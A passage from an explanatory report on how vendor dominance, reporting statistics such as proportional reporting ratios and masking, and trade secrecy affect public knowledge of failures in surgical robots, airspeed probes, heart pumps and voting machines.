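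Cost probably explains some of Philips's reluctance, but less than one would expect from the totals. Repairs would have cost much less in 2015, when fewer machines were in use, and Philips repaired ventilators in Japan that year. Competition may have made disclosure less attractive, since customers who lost faith in Philips could buy from ResMed.

These two cases can't show which factor matters most, because every factor favoured the A320. Outside witnesses seem the most important, though. Airbus could hardly have hidden the fault even if the repair had been expensive, because the NTSB already had the recorders and sent its own people to watch Thales examine the computers. No outsider watched Philips's engineers in the same way until the FDA inspected the company in August 2021, two months after the recall.

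### What a connected robot could change

The da Vinci 5, released in 2024, is the first da Vinci that lets surgeons feel how hard the instruments press on tissue, which requires the robot to measure force during the operation. Combined with the robot's fault codes and the use counters in its instruments, these measurements could give whoever holds them a fuller account of an operation than the surgeon's memory. Whether a measurement reaches Intuitive depends on what the robot stores, whether the hospital connects it, and what the hospital and Intuitive have agreed. The FDA's reporting rules do not determine this. They require reports of events but do not make a manufacturer publish its logs.

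If connected robots do send their fault codes to the manufacturer, it could learn of some malfunctions without a nurse noticing them or a hospital passing them on. This should raise the share of malfunctions that are reported, as long as the logs do not go unread, as Becton Dickinson's service records did.

Logs would also cover some failures much better than others. In Alemzadeh and colleagues' data, system errors, which the robot detects and codes itself, made up only 5% of reports. In 62% of these, the surgical team had to switch to a non-robotic operation. But a quarter of all reports concerned broken pieces falling into the patient, or torn tip covers and stray electric current. A robot may be unable to sense these problems, so the manufacturer would still depend on people to report them.

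A log should capture a loss of power. The petitioners who asked the FDA to seek a recall of the da Vinci 5 had to read 50 reports by hand and concluded that between 17 and 35 described a power failure. They had no count of operations, so they could not calculate a failure rate. With logs from every da Vinci 5, Intuitive could count the failures exactly and calculate the rate.

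## What a second supplier lets outsiders measure

Outsiders who cannot see a vendor's logs can still learn something about its product if a competing product is in use. They can compare the reports on the two products without knowing what share of either product's failures gets reported.

### Two counts instead of one

Suppose, with invented numbers, that vendor A's product has 500 public reports after 1,000,000 uses, and vendor B's has 100 after 100,000. As the formula R = N × h × s implies, A's 500 reports fit almost any harm rate on their own. With B's reports as well, an outsider can divide one product's reports per use by the other's:

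ratio of reports per use = ratio of harm rates × ratio of reporting shares

Product B has 10 reports per 10,000 uses and product A has 5. If the same share of each product's failures becomes public, B's harm rate is twice A's, whatever that share is. If B's failures are twice as likely to become public, the harm rates are equal.

| A's reporting share | B's reporting share | A's harm rate | B's harm rate |
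|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 5% | 1% | 2% |
| 5% | 10% | 1% | 1% |
| 5% | 20% | 1% | 0.5% |

An outsider still has to guess how the shares of injuries reported for the two products compare, but that is easier than guessing either share. If the same hospitals use both products, the same nurses notice the injuries and the same risk managers pass them on, so the shares should differ mainly because of what the manufacturers do. That difference can be large, as it was for staplers while Medtronic used the FDA's reporting exemption and Ethicon did not.

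The result is only a ratio. It can help a hospital choose between A and B, but a patient deciding whether to have the operation at all needs to know whether the harm rates are 0.1% and 0.2% or ten times that. The ratio also cannot show a fault that occurs equally often in both products.

### How a large product can hide a small one's faults

Often nobody outside the companies knows the number of uses either. Drug-safety researchers get round this with the proportional reporting ratio (PRR), which measures whether one kind of event makes up an unusually large part of a product's reports:

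PRR = [a/(a+b)] / [c/(c+d)]

Here a is the number of reports of the event for the product in question, and b is the number of its other reports. c and d are the same two counts for all other products in the database. The number of uses drops out because it multiplies a and b alike. The reporting share also drops out if all kinds of failure of the product are equally likely to become public. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) gives a common rule for when a result deserves a closer look: a PRR of at least 2, at least three reports, and a chi-square statistic (a test against chance) of at least 4.

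The weak point is the comparison group, which one large product can distort. These figures are invented:

| Product | Reports of the event | All reports | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small product | 10 | 100 | 10% |
| Dominant product | 900 | 1,000 | 90% |
| All others | 20 | 2,000 | 1% |

With the dominant product in the comparison group, 920 of 3,000 reports, or about 31%, describe the event. The small product's proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is 10% divided by 31%, or about 0.33, so it looks safer than average. Without the dominant product in the comparison group, the small product's PRR is 10% divided by 1%, or 10. Statisticians call this effect masking. The dominant product's own PRR is 63, so an analyst would investigate that product and probably overlook the small one.

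If the dominant vendor withheld 850 of its 900 reports, the small product's PRR would rise to about 3, enough to attract attention. Withholding reports can therefore expose faults in rivals' products that full reporting would have masked.

In *Assessing the Extent and Impact of the Masking Effect of Disproportionality Analyses* (2014), Maignen, Hauben and colleagues measured how common masking is. They examined almost 50,000 pairs of a drug and an event in EudraVigilance, a European database of suspected drug reactions, and in the drug company Pfizer's own database. Another product masked about 60% of the pairs to some degree in EudraVigilance and 84% in Pfizer's database. Pfizer's figure may be higher because a company's own database covers fewer products, so one of them can dominate it more easily. Most of the masking was slight, and important masking affected only 0.003% of pairs, mainly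 those with rarely reported events. But removing the product that masked most strongly revealed 974 new statistical signals in EudraVigilance, some of them genuine.

A small vendor's patients most need warnings about rarely reported events, so the low overall figure is only partly reassuring. Masking can also be severe for a particular kind of harm. *Glucocorticoid-centered drug spectrum of non-jaw osteonecrosis* used FDA drug reports to study bone death. The researchers calculated the reporting odds ratio, a close relative of the PRR for which 1 is neutral, for 34 drugs they had chosen as controls. The median was 0.16, and it rose to 0.38 after they removed 383,790 reports that named certain bone drugs or HIV drugs involved in lawsuits. Those reports contained 58% of all the bone death cases.

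Market share affects masking only through the number of reports. In *A Conceptual Approach to the Masking Effect of Measures of Disproportionality* (2014), Maignen and colleagues found that the drug with the most reports of an event causes the strongest masking of that event. That drug is often the market leader, but a smaller product could have the most reports if its patients are suing.

To deal with masking, analysts can repeat the calculation without the product suspected of causing it, as Cutroneo and colleagues recommend. They also advise against using these ratios to rank products by safety, since that would require equal reporting and a known number of uses. A PRR helps analysts decide which reports to read first. With only one vendor, it is harder to use even for that, because the comparison group must consist of other kinds of device. Stray current from a robot's scissors would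 look unusual beside reports on infusion pumps, even if Intuitive had made the scissors well.

### Airspeed probes after Air France 447

Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Automatic messages from the aircraft showed that its airspeed measurements had become inconsistent shortly before the crash. An airliner measures its speed with pitot probes, small tubes that sense the pressure of the oncoming air. Ice crystals can block them at high altitude. If the readings then disagree, the autopilot can disconnect, and the pilots have to fly by hand without a reliable speed reading.

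The A330 and its sister model, the A340, each have three probes. FlightGlobal reported that aviation authorities had approved only Thales and Goodrich probes for these aircraft. Flight 447 had Thales probes.

Conditions were good for a comparison because airlines flew the same aircraft types with different probes. A pilot whose speed display suddenly drops has no reason to be more likely to report it for one make of probe than another. Pilots should therefore have reported a similar share of events for each make, at least before the accident.

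Regulators soon acted on the difference. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Model A330–200 and –300 Series Airplanes* (2009), published on 3 September, followed a proposal from EASA. The directive cited findings that aircraft with certain Thales probes appeared more susceptible to bad weather. Thales's newer probe did better in heavy rain on the A320 but had not yet proved as robust as Goodrich's against high-altitude ice crystals. Airlines had 120 days to fit Goodrich probes in the captain's and standby positions, but could keep a Thales probe in the first officer's position if it was the newer model.

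A second supplier made the repair possible as well as the comparison. The FAA allowed 120 days for the repair partly because replacement parts were scarce. If Thales had been the only supplier, regulators would have had to choose between grounding the aircraft and relying on a newer probe that was still unproven in ice.

The comparison between the two makes of probe came late. Both were already in service, so the regulator could have asked for it before the accident. Aviation Week reported that problems with the Thales probes had recurred for at least two years, and that EASA officials had known of them since at least 2007. In December 2008 Airbus presented 17 cases of temporary blocking on its long-range aircraft since 2003, nine of them in 2008. In March 2009 EASA concluded that it did not need to make new probes mandatory. Crikey, an Australian news site, took the French investigators'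 second interim report to mean that Airbus had been slow to respond.

The evidence gathered after the accident also has weaknesses. The FAA's explanation contains no event rates for either make. After the crash made the news, airlines reported more airspeed problems, including old ones they had never mentioned. If the publicity made airlines with Thales probes search their records harder, Thales's reporting share would have risen relative to Goodrich's and exaggerated the difference, an effect Cutroneo and colleagues call notoriety bias. But regulators did not need a precise ratio to justify the change, because another approved probe was available and moderately strong evidence was enough.

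Goodrich's probes had done better against ice, but they had a different fault. In the same month as the FAA's order, EASA issued an emergency directive for inspections because of several reports of loose connections on the probes, according to Australian Aviation's *EASA AD for A330 pitots* (2009). A loose connection could leak air and give a wrong speed. The likely cause was incorrect tightening at the factory, and a later revision, EASA's *Pitot Probe Quick-Disconnect Union*, describes the remedy as a torque check.

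### Heart pumps before and after 2021

A left ventricular assist device is an implanted pump that helps a failing heart push blood around the body. Until 2021, American patients could get one from either of two main makers. Medtronic sold the HVAD, also known as HeartWare, and Thoratec, now part of Abbott, sold the HeartMate II and its successor, the HeartMate 3.

Medtronic stopped selling the HVAD, a heart pump, on 3 June 2021. Medtronic (2021) said its main reason was a growing body of comparisons in which HVAD patients had more strokes and other neurological problems, and died more often, than patients with other pumps. It also cited HVADs that failed to restart after stopping.

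A pump that will not restart is easy to recognise as faulty without a rival product for comparison. Medtronic's *Urgent Field Safety Notice* (2021) reported 106 complaints of delayed or failed restarts since January 2009. Fourteen patients had died and 13 had needed the pump removed. Three production lots carried a higher risk, and the failure rate among other pumps was about 0.4%.

Strokes are much harder to attribute because patients with any of these pumps have them. A doctor who saw a stroke in an HVAD patient had little reason to blame the HVAD in particular, and the excess became visible only when the HVAD was compared with another pump. The review *Contemporary Mechanical Support Devices for Temporary and Long-Term Applications* describes the ENDURANCE trial, which compared the HVAD with the HeartMate II in 446 patients who were not awaiting a transplant. Strokes affected 29.7% of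 the HVAD group and 12.1% of the HeartMate II group. Survival was almost the same, and the FDA approved the HVAD for permanent use in September 2017.

The case for withdrawal became stronger once doctors could compare the HVAD with the HeartMate 3. *Concordance of Treatment Effect* (Pagani, Cantor and colleagues, 2021) used Intermacs, a registry of American heart-pump patients, to compare 2,012 patients who received the HVAD's type of pump between August 2017 and June 2019 with 2,436 who received the HeartMate 3's type. After a year, 79% of the HVAD group and 88% of the HeartMate 3 group were alive. Sicker patients might have been getting the HVAD, so the researchers also compared 1,400 patients from each group, matched on their characteristics. The gap narrowed only slightly, to 80% against 87%.

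The study also estimated that the HVAD tripled the risk of death, which is hard to reconcile with its own survival figures. Within a year, 20% of matched HVAD patients died, about one and a half times the 13% among the others. The survival gap is safer to rely on, and seven extra deaths per 100 patients in a year is reason enough to prefer the other pump. *Five-Year Outcome After Continuous Flow LVAD*, an Italian study that appeared after the withdrawal, found a larger gap after five years. Among 130 matched pairs, 41.7% of HVAD patients survived, compared with 64.1% of HeartMate 3 patients.

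None of these studies depended on incident reports. A registry records each implant and what happens to the patient, whether or not anyone blames the pump, so researchers know how many pumps were implanted and largely avoid having to estimate what share of problems gets reported. Hospitals must send their data to Intermacs to be certified for these implants. Once there was a second supplier, researchers could use the registry to make a trustworthy comparison between pumps.

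Having an alternative also made it easier to withdraw the HVAD. Medtronic named the availability of other pumps as one of its reasons, and the FDA's *Stop New Implants of the Medtronic HVAD System* (2021) told doctors to use an alternative such as the HeartMate 3. The HVAD brought in $141 million in Medtronic's 2021 financial year, but the company expected its earnings to stay the same or rise slightly as a result of the decision.

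Almost every new patient has since received the same product. *A Decade of Durable Mechanical Circulatory Support with HeartMate 3* reports that 99.8% of first implants in the registry's 2022 group used the HeartMate 3's type of pump. This raises the question of whether too many patients die with the pump. CBS News' *FDA database that tracks heart device harms may miss red flags*, a KFF Health News investigation, found more than 4,500 reports since August 2017 in which the pump may have contributed to a death. In nearly 90% of them, the manufacturer said it had found no problem with the device or its use. Madris Kinard, a former FDA official, called the number a safety signal.

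Pagani, who leads the task force that oversees Intermacs, told KFF Health News that the registry had recorded 12,000 to 14,000 HeartMate 3 implants, which works out to roughly one death report for every three implants. These patients had end-stage heart failure, and published research puts their chance of living five years at only a little better than even, so many of them would have died whatever pump they had. Before 2021 an analyst could have compared their death rate with that of HVAD patients, but no other pump is in current use.

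Without a second supplier, the HeartMate 3 can be compared only with past results. For one later problem, the FDA said the number of deaths appeared consistent with the original clinical trial. *Hemocompatibility and Long‐Term Outcomes in HeartWare Versus HeartMate II Versus HeartMate 3* compared the pump with the two older ones in 327 patients and found that it did best. Such studies can check whether the pump was an improvement, but they cannot show whether a newer design would do better still. Surgeons' skill and patient selection have also changed since the older pumps were common.

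Even without a rival pump, data from the Intermacs registry could show, for example, whether survival is falling or varies between hospitals, but the data are proprietary. A hospital can compare its results only with an average of the others. Federal agencies had paid about $15 million over ten years for the registry. The FDA monitors its annual reports, and manufacturers may use the data to analyse their own devices.

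Doctors can see the pump's best-known fault since then on a scan, so finding it did not require a comparison. Material can build up around the tube that carries blood out of the pump and squeeze it until the flow drops. Healio (2024) reported that the FDA linked the problem to 273 injuries and 14 deaths when it announced a recall covering 13,883 devices. The recall changed the advice to doctors and left the pumps in use. Keck Medicine's *Is the FDA HeartMate 3 Recall a Setback for Cardiology?* puts the rate of blockage at 0.24% two years after the implant and 2.06% after five.

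Even here the public did not learn of the complication quickly. CBS News' *FDA announces recall of heart pumps linked to deaths and injuries* found at least 130 reports in MAUDE that mentioned it, the earliest from 2020 or before. Surgeons had noticed it years before the recall. The total number of implants is proprietary, and the injury rate depends on which available figure is used. The 273 injuries are 2% of the 13,883 recalled devices but about 1.1% of the roughly 24,200 pumps that recall notices list as distributed worldwide. The FDA would have had no replacement to offer if it had wanted the pump off the market, a possibility about which Pagani said, "We are in trouble."

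Doctors may again be able to compare rival heart pumps. Michigan Medicine's *National study underway to test new mechanical heart pump* describes a trial that randomly assigns two-thirds of its patients to a newer pump, the BrioVAD, and one-third to the HeartMate 3. In April 2026, Montefiore Einstein, a participating hospital, listed the trial as still recruiting, with main results due around February 2028. Until then, doctors cannot know how much of the HeartMate 3's remaining stroke risk comes from the pump rather than the patients.

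### Spine robots: several vendors and no denominator

Spine robots guide surgeons as they place screws in the vertebrae. One company, Mazor, now owned by Medtronic, had the American market to itself from 2004 until 2016. Kirchner, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Reported Events Associated With Spine Robots*, collected the MAUDE reports from August 2017, when a third maker had entered, to November 2021. They found 263 reports describing 265 events:

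| Robot | Maker | Events | Share | Most common event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazor X | Medtronic | 108 | 41% | Misplaced screw, no consequence |
| Mazor X Stealth | Medtronic | 104 | 39% | Misplaced screw, no consequence |
| ROSA ONE | Zimmer Biomet | 32 | 12% | Mechanical failure |
| Excelsius GPS | Globus Medical | 13 | 5% | Misplaced screw, second operation |
| ROSA | Zimmer Biomet | 5 | 2% | Software failure |
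| Pulse | NuVasive | 3 | 1% | Misplaced screw, no consequence |

Mazor robots account for 80% of the events, but Kirchner and colleagues warn that this probably reflects Mazor's market share. They had no count of operations for any robot, so they could not calculate event rates. Their best evidence of market share was the number of published studies on each system.

Mazor's share of operations is missing, and it could reverse the conclusion. If Mazor robots did 80% of the operations, their rate of reported events would equal their rivals'. At 60%, it would be about 2.7 times as high, and at 90%, less than half as high. The comparison also assumes that the same share of events was reported for Mazor robots and their rivals.

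A proportional reporting ratio (PRR) can be calculated without the number of operations. Mechanical failures make up 14 of the ROSA ONE's 32 events (44%), but only 9 of the other robots' 233 (4%). The ROSA ONE's PRR for mechanical failure is therefore about 11, as is its PRR for software failure. These are strong signals by the usual thresholds, but they have at least three possible explanations. The robot may break down more often than its rivals. It may misplace fewer screws, which would make breakdowns a larger share of its reports. Or Zimmer Biomet may report breakdowns that Medtronic does not consider reportable. A count of operations would help separate the first two explanations, and hospital records of breakdowns would test the third.

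The same gap appears in robotic hip replacement. Graefe, Kirchner and colleagues (2024), in *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty*, found 521 reports but could not turn them into rates. When there are several vendors, outsiders can count the reports for each one, but companies and hospitals still hold the operation counts needed to calculate rates.

### What new rivals to the da Vinci will make measurable

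The FDA cleared Medtronic's Hugo, a direct competitor to Intuitive's da Vinci, in December 2025. *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots* (Kelly, 2026) describes a steady stream of new systems, many aimed at Intuitive's market.

Outsiders should be able to compare malfunction rates before they can compare injury rates. Suppose surgeons do 5,000 operations with a new robot in its first year. At the rates that Alemzadeh and colleagues found for 2000 to 2013, an equally reliable robot would produce about 23 malfunction reports and 4 reports of injury or death, if the same share of events were reported. If the new robot had twice as many of both kinds of event, the counts would be 46 and 8. Chance could easily double the injury and death count but would very rarely double the malfunction count. Outsiders may therefore need several years, or several new robots, before they can say much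 about injuries.

Early figures will probably be unfair to the newcomer. Surgeons take time to learn a new system, about 25 to 30 operations for spine robots, and a new product may attract more reports because people are watching it. A fair comparison would also have to compare the same types of surgery, since Alemzadeh and colleagues estimated death rates that differed ninefold between types. Above all, Medtronic would have to publish how many operations surgeons do with Hugo. Intuitive has given investors such figures for the da Vinci, but Medtronic sells thousands of other products and has less reason to.

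Reports on the da Vinci will make up most of any pool of surgical robot reports for years, so analysts looking for faults in Hugo should run their calculations both with and without the da Vinci reports.

New rivals could also allow a direct test of the suppression claim. Some hospitals will own both robots and could log every malfunction on each, then check how many reached the public database. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 of 200 da Vinci malfunctions (15%) and 20 of 40 Hugo malfunctions (50%) appear there. Most of the difference would have to come from the manufacturers, since the same staff noticed and passed on both sets. The hospitals would have to do the matching themselves because the FDA removes their names from the reports. A single comparison could not separate the effect of dominance from the habits of the two companies, but repeating it as Intuitive's market share fell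 would show whether its reporting improved.

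## Voting machines: failures that only the vendor can connect

An American county usually runs its elections on one vendor's system, so its officials can't compare two makes of machine as a hospital with two makes of surgical robot can. To learn whether a fault is common, they have to hear from other counties with the same machines, whereas the vendor already hears from all of those counties.

### How a county gets its machines

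States and localities choose their own voting systems. *Federal Standards and Guidelines for Voting Systems* (Shanton, 2023) describes how those systems are tested and certified. The vendor tests the system first and can then submit it to an accredited laboratory, which tests it against the guidelines of the Election Assistance Commission (EAC), a federal agency Congress created in 2002. If the system conforms, the EAC can certify it. Many states also test a sample machine against their own rules.

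County staff check each machine on delivery. Around each election, they cast a known set of test votes and see whether the totals match. Some places also test a few randomly chosen machines on election day, which can catch malicious code that runs only while the polls are open. Afterwards, officials may compare a sample of paper ballots with the machine count.

Federal law makes certification of voting machines voluntary, but by 2020 the laws of 37 states and the District of Columbia applied some or all of the federal programme, so vendors have a strong reason to seek certification.

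These checks can show that a machine handled one county's ballot correctly, but not what went wrong elsewhere. More than 8,000 local jurisdictions run American elections. A clerk who fixes a problem by restarting a scanner has little reason to tell anyone except the vendor. Some contracts require officials to report malfunctions to the vendor but don't require the vendor to share other customers' reports.

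### Fourteen failures that came back

Norden's *Voting System Failures*, published in 2010 by the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, reviewed hundreds of problems reported over the previous eight years and examined 14 closely. The 14 cases occurred in nine states and the District of Columbia between November 2002 and March 2009. In most, machines miscounted or lost votes at least temporarily, from a few dozen to tens of thousands. Most of the election officials said nobody had warned them, though in most cases the vendor knew or should have known of the fault, often because another county had reported it.

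The best-documented case began in Butler County, Ohio, after the March 2008 primary. Staff reconciling the totals noticed that the central server had dropped votes from some memory cards while listing those cards as counted. The vendor, Premier (formerly Diebold), blamed the county's antivirus software and human error. The county's election director, Betty McGary, rejected this explanation, and in August county and state officials simulated the count eight times, sometimes with the antivirus software on and sometimes with it off. The server lost votes either way. Premier then conceded that an error in its own software could drop votes when several cards uploaded at once. Ohio found that the error had initially dropped at least 1,000 votes in nine of the 44 counties that used Premier's systems, and Premier warned customers in more than 30 states.

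In 2004, a technician in DuPage County, Illinois, had described what looks like the same fault, in which the server marked a card's upload as successful but recorded zero ballots from it. The note remained in a county election summary for four years. The fault would also have been rarer with fewer simultaneous uploads, so a small county could easily have gone years without seeing it.

In November 2008, officials in Humboldt County, California, found that Premier's software had dropped about 200 ballots. They discovered this by scanning every paper ballot a second time on another company's scanner. Premier had known of the problem since October 2004 and had emailed the affected California counties a way to avoid it, but California's secretary of state later called the email vague. The Humboldt clerk who received it had left office, and her successor, Carolyn Crnich, found no record of it.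 A vendor's private email can fail as a warning even when the vendor sends it in good faith, because it depends on one official keeping it and understanding why it matters.

The study can't show how often faults recur. In a letter to Dominion, the Brennan Center (2010) said that all 14 cases involved previously reported malfunctions that had reappeared in later elections. But the cases seem to have been chosen partly because the malfunctions recurred, and the hundreds of other reports usually lacked enough detail to match one fault with another. The study does establish that a vendor could know for years about a fault that lost votes without its customers knowing.

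### The proposed database and the rules in 2026

Norden proposed that a federal agency run a public, searchable database of voting system failures. The table compares this proposal with the situation in 2026.

| Proposal in 2010 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| A national database that officials, vendors and voters can add to | Congress has not created one |
| Vendors must report known and suspected failures, complaints, warranty claims and lawsuits | Vendors in the EAC's voluntary programme must report malfunctions |
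| An agency investigates, with power to demand documents | The EAC can investigate systems it has certified, and vendors agree to cooperate |
| Fines for vendors that do not report or repair faults | The EAC can withdraw a system's certification |

Some smaller proposals did better. California passed a law requiring vendors to tell the state and affected counties about defects, as North Carolina had in 2005. The Brennan Center (2010) also asked Dominion, ES&S, Hart and MicroVote to publish lists of their known malfunctions before that November's election, but there is no sign that any did. In his testimony to a House committee, *The 2010 Election*, Norden (2011) still asked for better tracking of failures. *A Framework for Election Vendor Oversight* (Norden, Deluzio and Ramachandran, 2019) noted that the EAC's budget had fallen from $18 million in 2010 to $9.2 million, which would have made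 it hard for the agency to run a large database.

The main federal reporting duty now comes from the Election Assistance Commission's *Voting System Testing and Certification Program Manual Version 3.0*. A vendor that joins the programme agrees to report any failure that impairs the "confidentiality, integrity, or availability" of a voting system in use, unless operators or administrators alone caused it. This is broader than the 2010 rule, which covered only failures that stopped a system during a federal election or lost data. The vendor must report within 15 business days of the malfunction, whereas a medical device maker has 30 days from when it learns of an event. The final report has no fixed deadline and is due once the vendor has found the cause and developed a permanent fix. The vendor must also send the EAC any technical bulletin within 24 hours of issuing it to customers.

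Reports from election officials are voluntary, and the EAC does not accept anonymous ones. It sends a report to other places with similar systems only after the report is complete, someone else who was present has confirmed it, and the state's chief election official has verified it. These conditions keep out rumours, which is valuable in elections, but they also give busy clerks reasons not to report.

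The system can work when a county does report. In 2010 Cuyahoga County, Ohio, told the EAC that about 10% of its ES&S machines had powered down and frozen in tests before a primary. The EAC warned other users of the machines, though it took two months.

The deadline for vendors may fall from 15 days to two, a change listed in a summary in the Election Assistance Commission's *Approving VSTL Program Manual Version 3.1* (2026). But in March 2026 the commissioners voted to approve a companion manual for test laboratories, and they do not appear to have adopted the new version of the manual that binds vendors. The commission's *End-of-Life Certification Review and Recission Policy* (2026), issued that January, still amended version 3.0.

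In the defence act for 2026, Congress made penetration testing, in which experts try to break into a system, a condition of federal certification. According to the Election Assistance Commission's *NDAA and EAC Penetration Testing Policy* (2026), the agency had required such tests since late 2022, and vendors and the laboratories manage them. The tests may find weaknesses before a sale, but counties cannot learn from them about failures that happen afterwards.

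### Sarasota's missing votes

Incidents are hardest to settle when nobody can tell whether the machine failed. In November 2006, voters in Sarasota County, Florida, used ES&S iVotronic touchscreens, which produced no paper ballots. In the race for a seat in Congress, the machines recorded no choice for about 18,000 people, roughly 15% of those who used them, compared with under 3% of people who voted by post on paper. The number of machine voters with no recorded choice was almost 50 times the 369-vote margin by which Republican Vern Buchanan beat Democrat Christine Jennings.

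ES&S had written to Florida election officials in August about slow touchscreens. A filter in the iVotronic's software waited for several consistent readings before highlighting a choice, and on some machines the wait was longer than voters would expect. A voter could plausibly touch a name, see nothing happen and move on. Sarasota was still using that version of the software in November.

Jennings challenged the result in court and asked to have experts examine the source code. ES&S argued that the code was a trade secret. In December 2006 a state judge, William Gary, refused the request, finding that the claim of lost votes rested on conjecture, and an appeals court let the refusal stand. Jennings therefore needed evidence of a software fault before she could see the code, even though that evidence might have been in the code itself. Protect Democracy's *Election Equipment Vendors Play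 a Key, and Under Examined, Role* (2018) quotes a description of the litigation as, for this reason, "utterly inconclusive" about the missing votes.

Other people were also allowed to test the machines. Florida officials ran mock elections on some of them and found no fault. The state then gave the source code to a team of computer scientists led from Florida State University, who reported in February 2007 that they had found security weaknesses but no software error that would explain the missing votes. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, checked that a sample of machines had the certified software, cast test ballots and deliberately misaligned touchscreens. In February 2008 it reported finding no problem, though it could not give absolute assurance, and the House dismissed Jennings's challenge.

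The ballot layout is the most likely explanation. The congressional race appeared at the top of a screen, above the much longer list of candidates for governor, and many voters may have overlooked it. The political scientists Laurin Frisina, Michael Herron and colleagues concluded this in 2008, partly because voters in other Florida counties with iVotronics had skipped the attorney general's race unusually often when it shared a screen with the governor's. ES&S says testing supports its position that its machines were not at fault. ProPublica still described the cause as unclear in 2019, and without paper ballots nobody can rule out that slow screens added to the number of skipped votes.

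ES&S disclosed the slow screens to election officials but not to voters. The state's team and the GAO were reputable, but Jennings, who had the strongest motive to find a fault, could not examine the code. A smaller vendor could have made the same trade-secret argument, so Sarasota is better evidence about secrecy and paperless machines than about market dominance.

A similar dispute arose in Georgia in 2018, when more than 150,000 voters had no recorded vote for lieutenant governor. The machines, which ES&S maintained, again had no paper backup. ES&S said that it could not update the software and that the state was responsible.

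### How investigators found the Tennessee fault

In October 2021 Williamson County, Tennessee, held a city election on Dominion equipment. Voters made their choices on a touchscreen that printed a paper ballot with a square barcode, and a scanner read the barcode and counted the vote. When the polls closed, seven of the 18 scanners reported fewer votes than ballots taken in. Officials could recount the paper, so the fault did not decide the election.

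Tennessee's secretary of state asked the EAC to investigate. The inquiry went through these steps:

1. In January 2022 EAC staff and its accredited laboratories went to the county, ran ballots through the scanners and reproduced the fault.
2. They compared the scanners' logs with the wrong totals, and found that the shortfall began after a scanner logged an error in reading a barcode.
3. In February Dominion gave the EAC its own analysis of the code. A misread barcode could make the scanner label a ballot as provisional, meaning one that officials set aside until they have checked the voter's eligibility. The software then failed to clear the label, so the scanner left every later ballot out of its totals too.
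4. Dominion changed the software to clear the label after each ballot. The laboratories tested the change, and the EAC approved it and published its findings at the end of March.

The Tennessee inquiry took about five months, roughly as long as Butler County and Ohio needed to get an answer from Premier in 2008. Butler County had to overcome a wrong explanation from Premier, while in Tennessee a federal agency reproduced the fault and published the result for every user of the system. The faulty code was in two certified versions of Dominion's software, so other counties also needed the fix.

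The EAC still depended on Dominion to explain why the fault happened. The EAC's involvement mattered because its own testers had seen the fault, and Dominion had to account for it. The investigation also depended on paper ballots and on officials who compared them with the totals. On Sarasota's machines, a comparable fault might have been mistaken for voters skipping a race.

### Did breaking up ES&S change disclosure?

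In March 2010, the Justice Department sued to make ES&S sell Premier, the former Diebold business. Norden notes that, under the proposed settlement, counties with Premier equipment could choose either ES&S or the buyer, Dominion, to service it. The sale could have been a test of the claim that dominance suppresses failure reports. If the claim is true, counties should have learned of more faults, and sooner, after the sale.

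Nobody appears to have measured whether competition increased incident reports. Comparing reports before and after 2010 would not work because there was almost no federal record before then. The Election Assistance Commission certified its first voting system in February 2009, and about 99% of jurisdictions in 2010 were using equipment outside its reporting rules. Any later rise in reports could come from the spread of certified machines rather than from competition.

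A better test would compare service companies. For a time, ES&S and Dominion could both service the same Premier machines, with the same software faults, in different counties. Researchers could ask counties for their old correspondence and compare how soon each company warned its customers about a given fault. Counties chose their service company, so those that picked Dominion may have differed from those that stayed with ES&S, but both groups would have had the same equipment.

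The Brennan Center's cases offer a little indirect evidence about the effect of competition. All 14 happened before ES&S bought Premier in September 2009, while ES&S, Premier, Sequoia and Hart were all still selling voting systems. Competition among these four large vendors did not make them reliably warn their customers. Greater concentration could still have made matters worse, but breaking up ES&S could at best have restored a market in which counties were already missing warnings.

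### Errors and fraud claims in November 2026

Before the November 2026 midterm elections, social media users circulated reports of touchscreens choosing the wrong candidate, as they had in earlier election years. ABC News' *Why reported challenges with touchscreen voting machines don't signal election rigging* (2026) explained why such problems are not evidence of fraud. A sister of the singer Dolly Parton said that a machine had switched her vote. Nissenbaum (2026), in *Dolly Parton's sister claimed a voting machine switched her vote*, reported that officials found no evidence of this, and that poorly calibrated screens and voters' own mistakes are well-known causes of such complaints. Counties should fix badly calibrated screens, but a calibration fault does not show that anyone tried to change votes.

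Some equipment failed on election day. *Tabulator issue causes brief pause in ballot counting in Alaiedon Township* (Bouffard, 2026) reports that a problem with a tabulator, the machine that counts ballots, briefly stopped the count in the Michigan township, and that officials quickly resolved it. *As Milwaukee struggles to run a smooth election* (Shur, 2026) describes a series of small errors with tabulators and poll numbers in Milwaukee. The city's past mistakes had already made it a target for Republican critics, so these errors could add to distrust.

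The most disruptive of these problems was in Westchester County, New York, during a close House race. *Westchester voting machines down leading to delay in Lawler's district* (Knox, 2026) reported that morning that machines were rejecting ballots because of their thickness. A few hours later, *Problem with paper ballots causes delays in New York's Westchester County* (O'Bier, 2026) described a problem with the ballots' barcode and said that officials were still looking for the cause. Right-wing influencers alleged fraud without evidence, according to *Ballot machine glitch hits New York county in tight House race* (Okogba, 2026), while election officials insisted that they would count every ballot.

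The cause of the problem determines whether other counties are likely to hear about it through the EAC. If a certified machine malfunctioned on 3 November, the vendor's report was due around 25 November. If the county or its printer produced ballots that the machines could not read, the vendor may have had nothing to report, although another county could make the same mistake in the next election.

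## Trade secrets and contract terms that limit outside testing

Outsiders who want to know why a product failed can ask for the company's records or test the product. Trade secret law may block access to the records, as it did when a Florida judge denied Christine Jennings the source code of Sarasota's voting machines. A contract may also forbid testing, even if the customer who bought the machine wants it. Blocking tests can do more lasting damage, because a court can later order a company to hand over existing records but not the results of a test that nobody ran.

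### What counts as confidential

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request records from a US federal agency, subject to nine exemptions. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and other confidential commercial information that the agency obtained from someone else. Companies usually mark such material "confidential business information".

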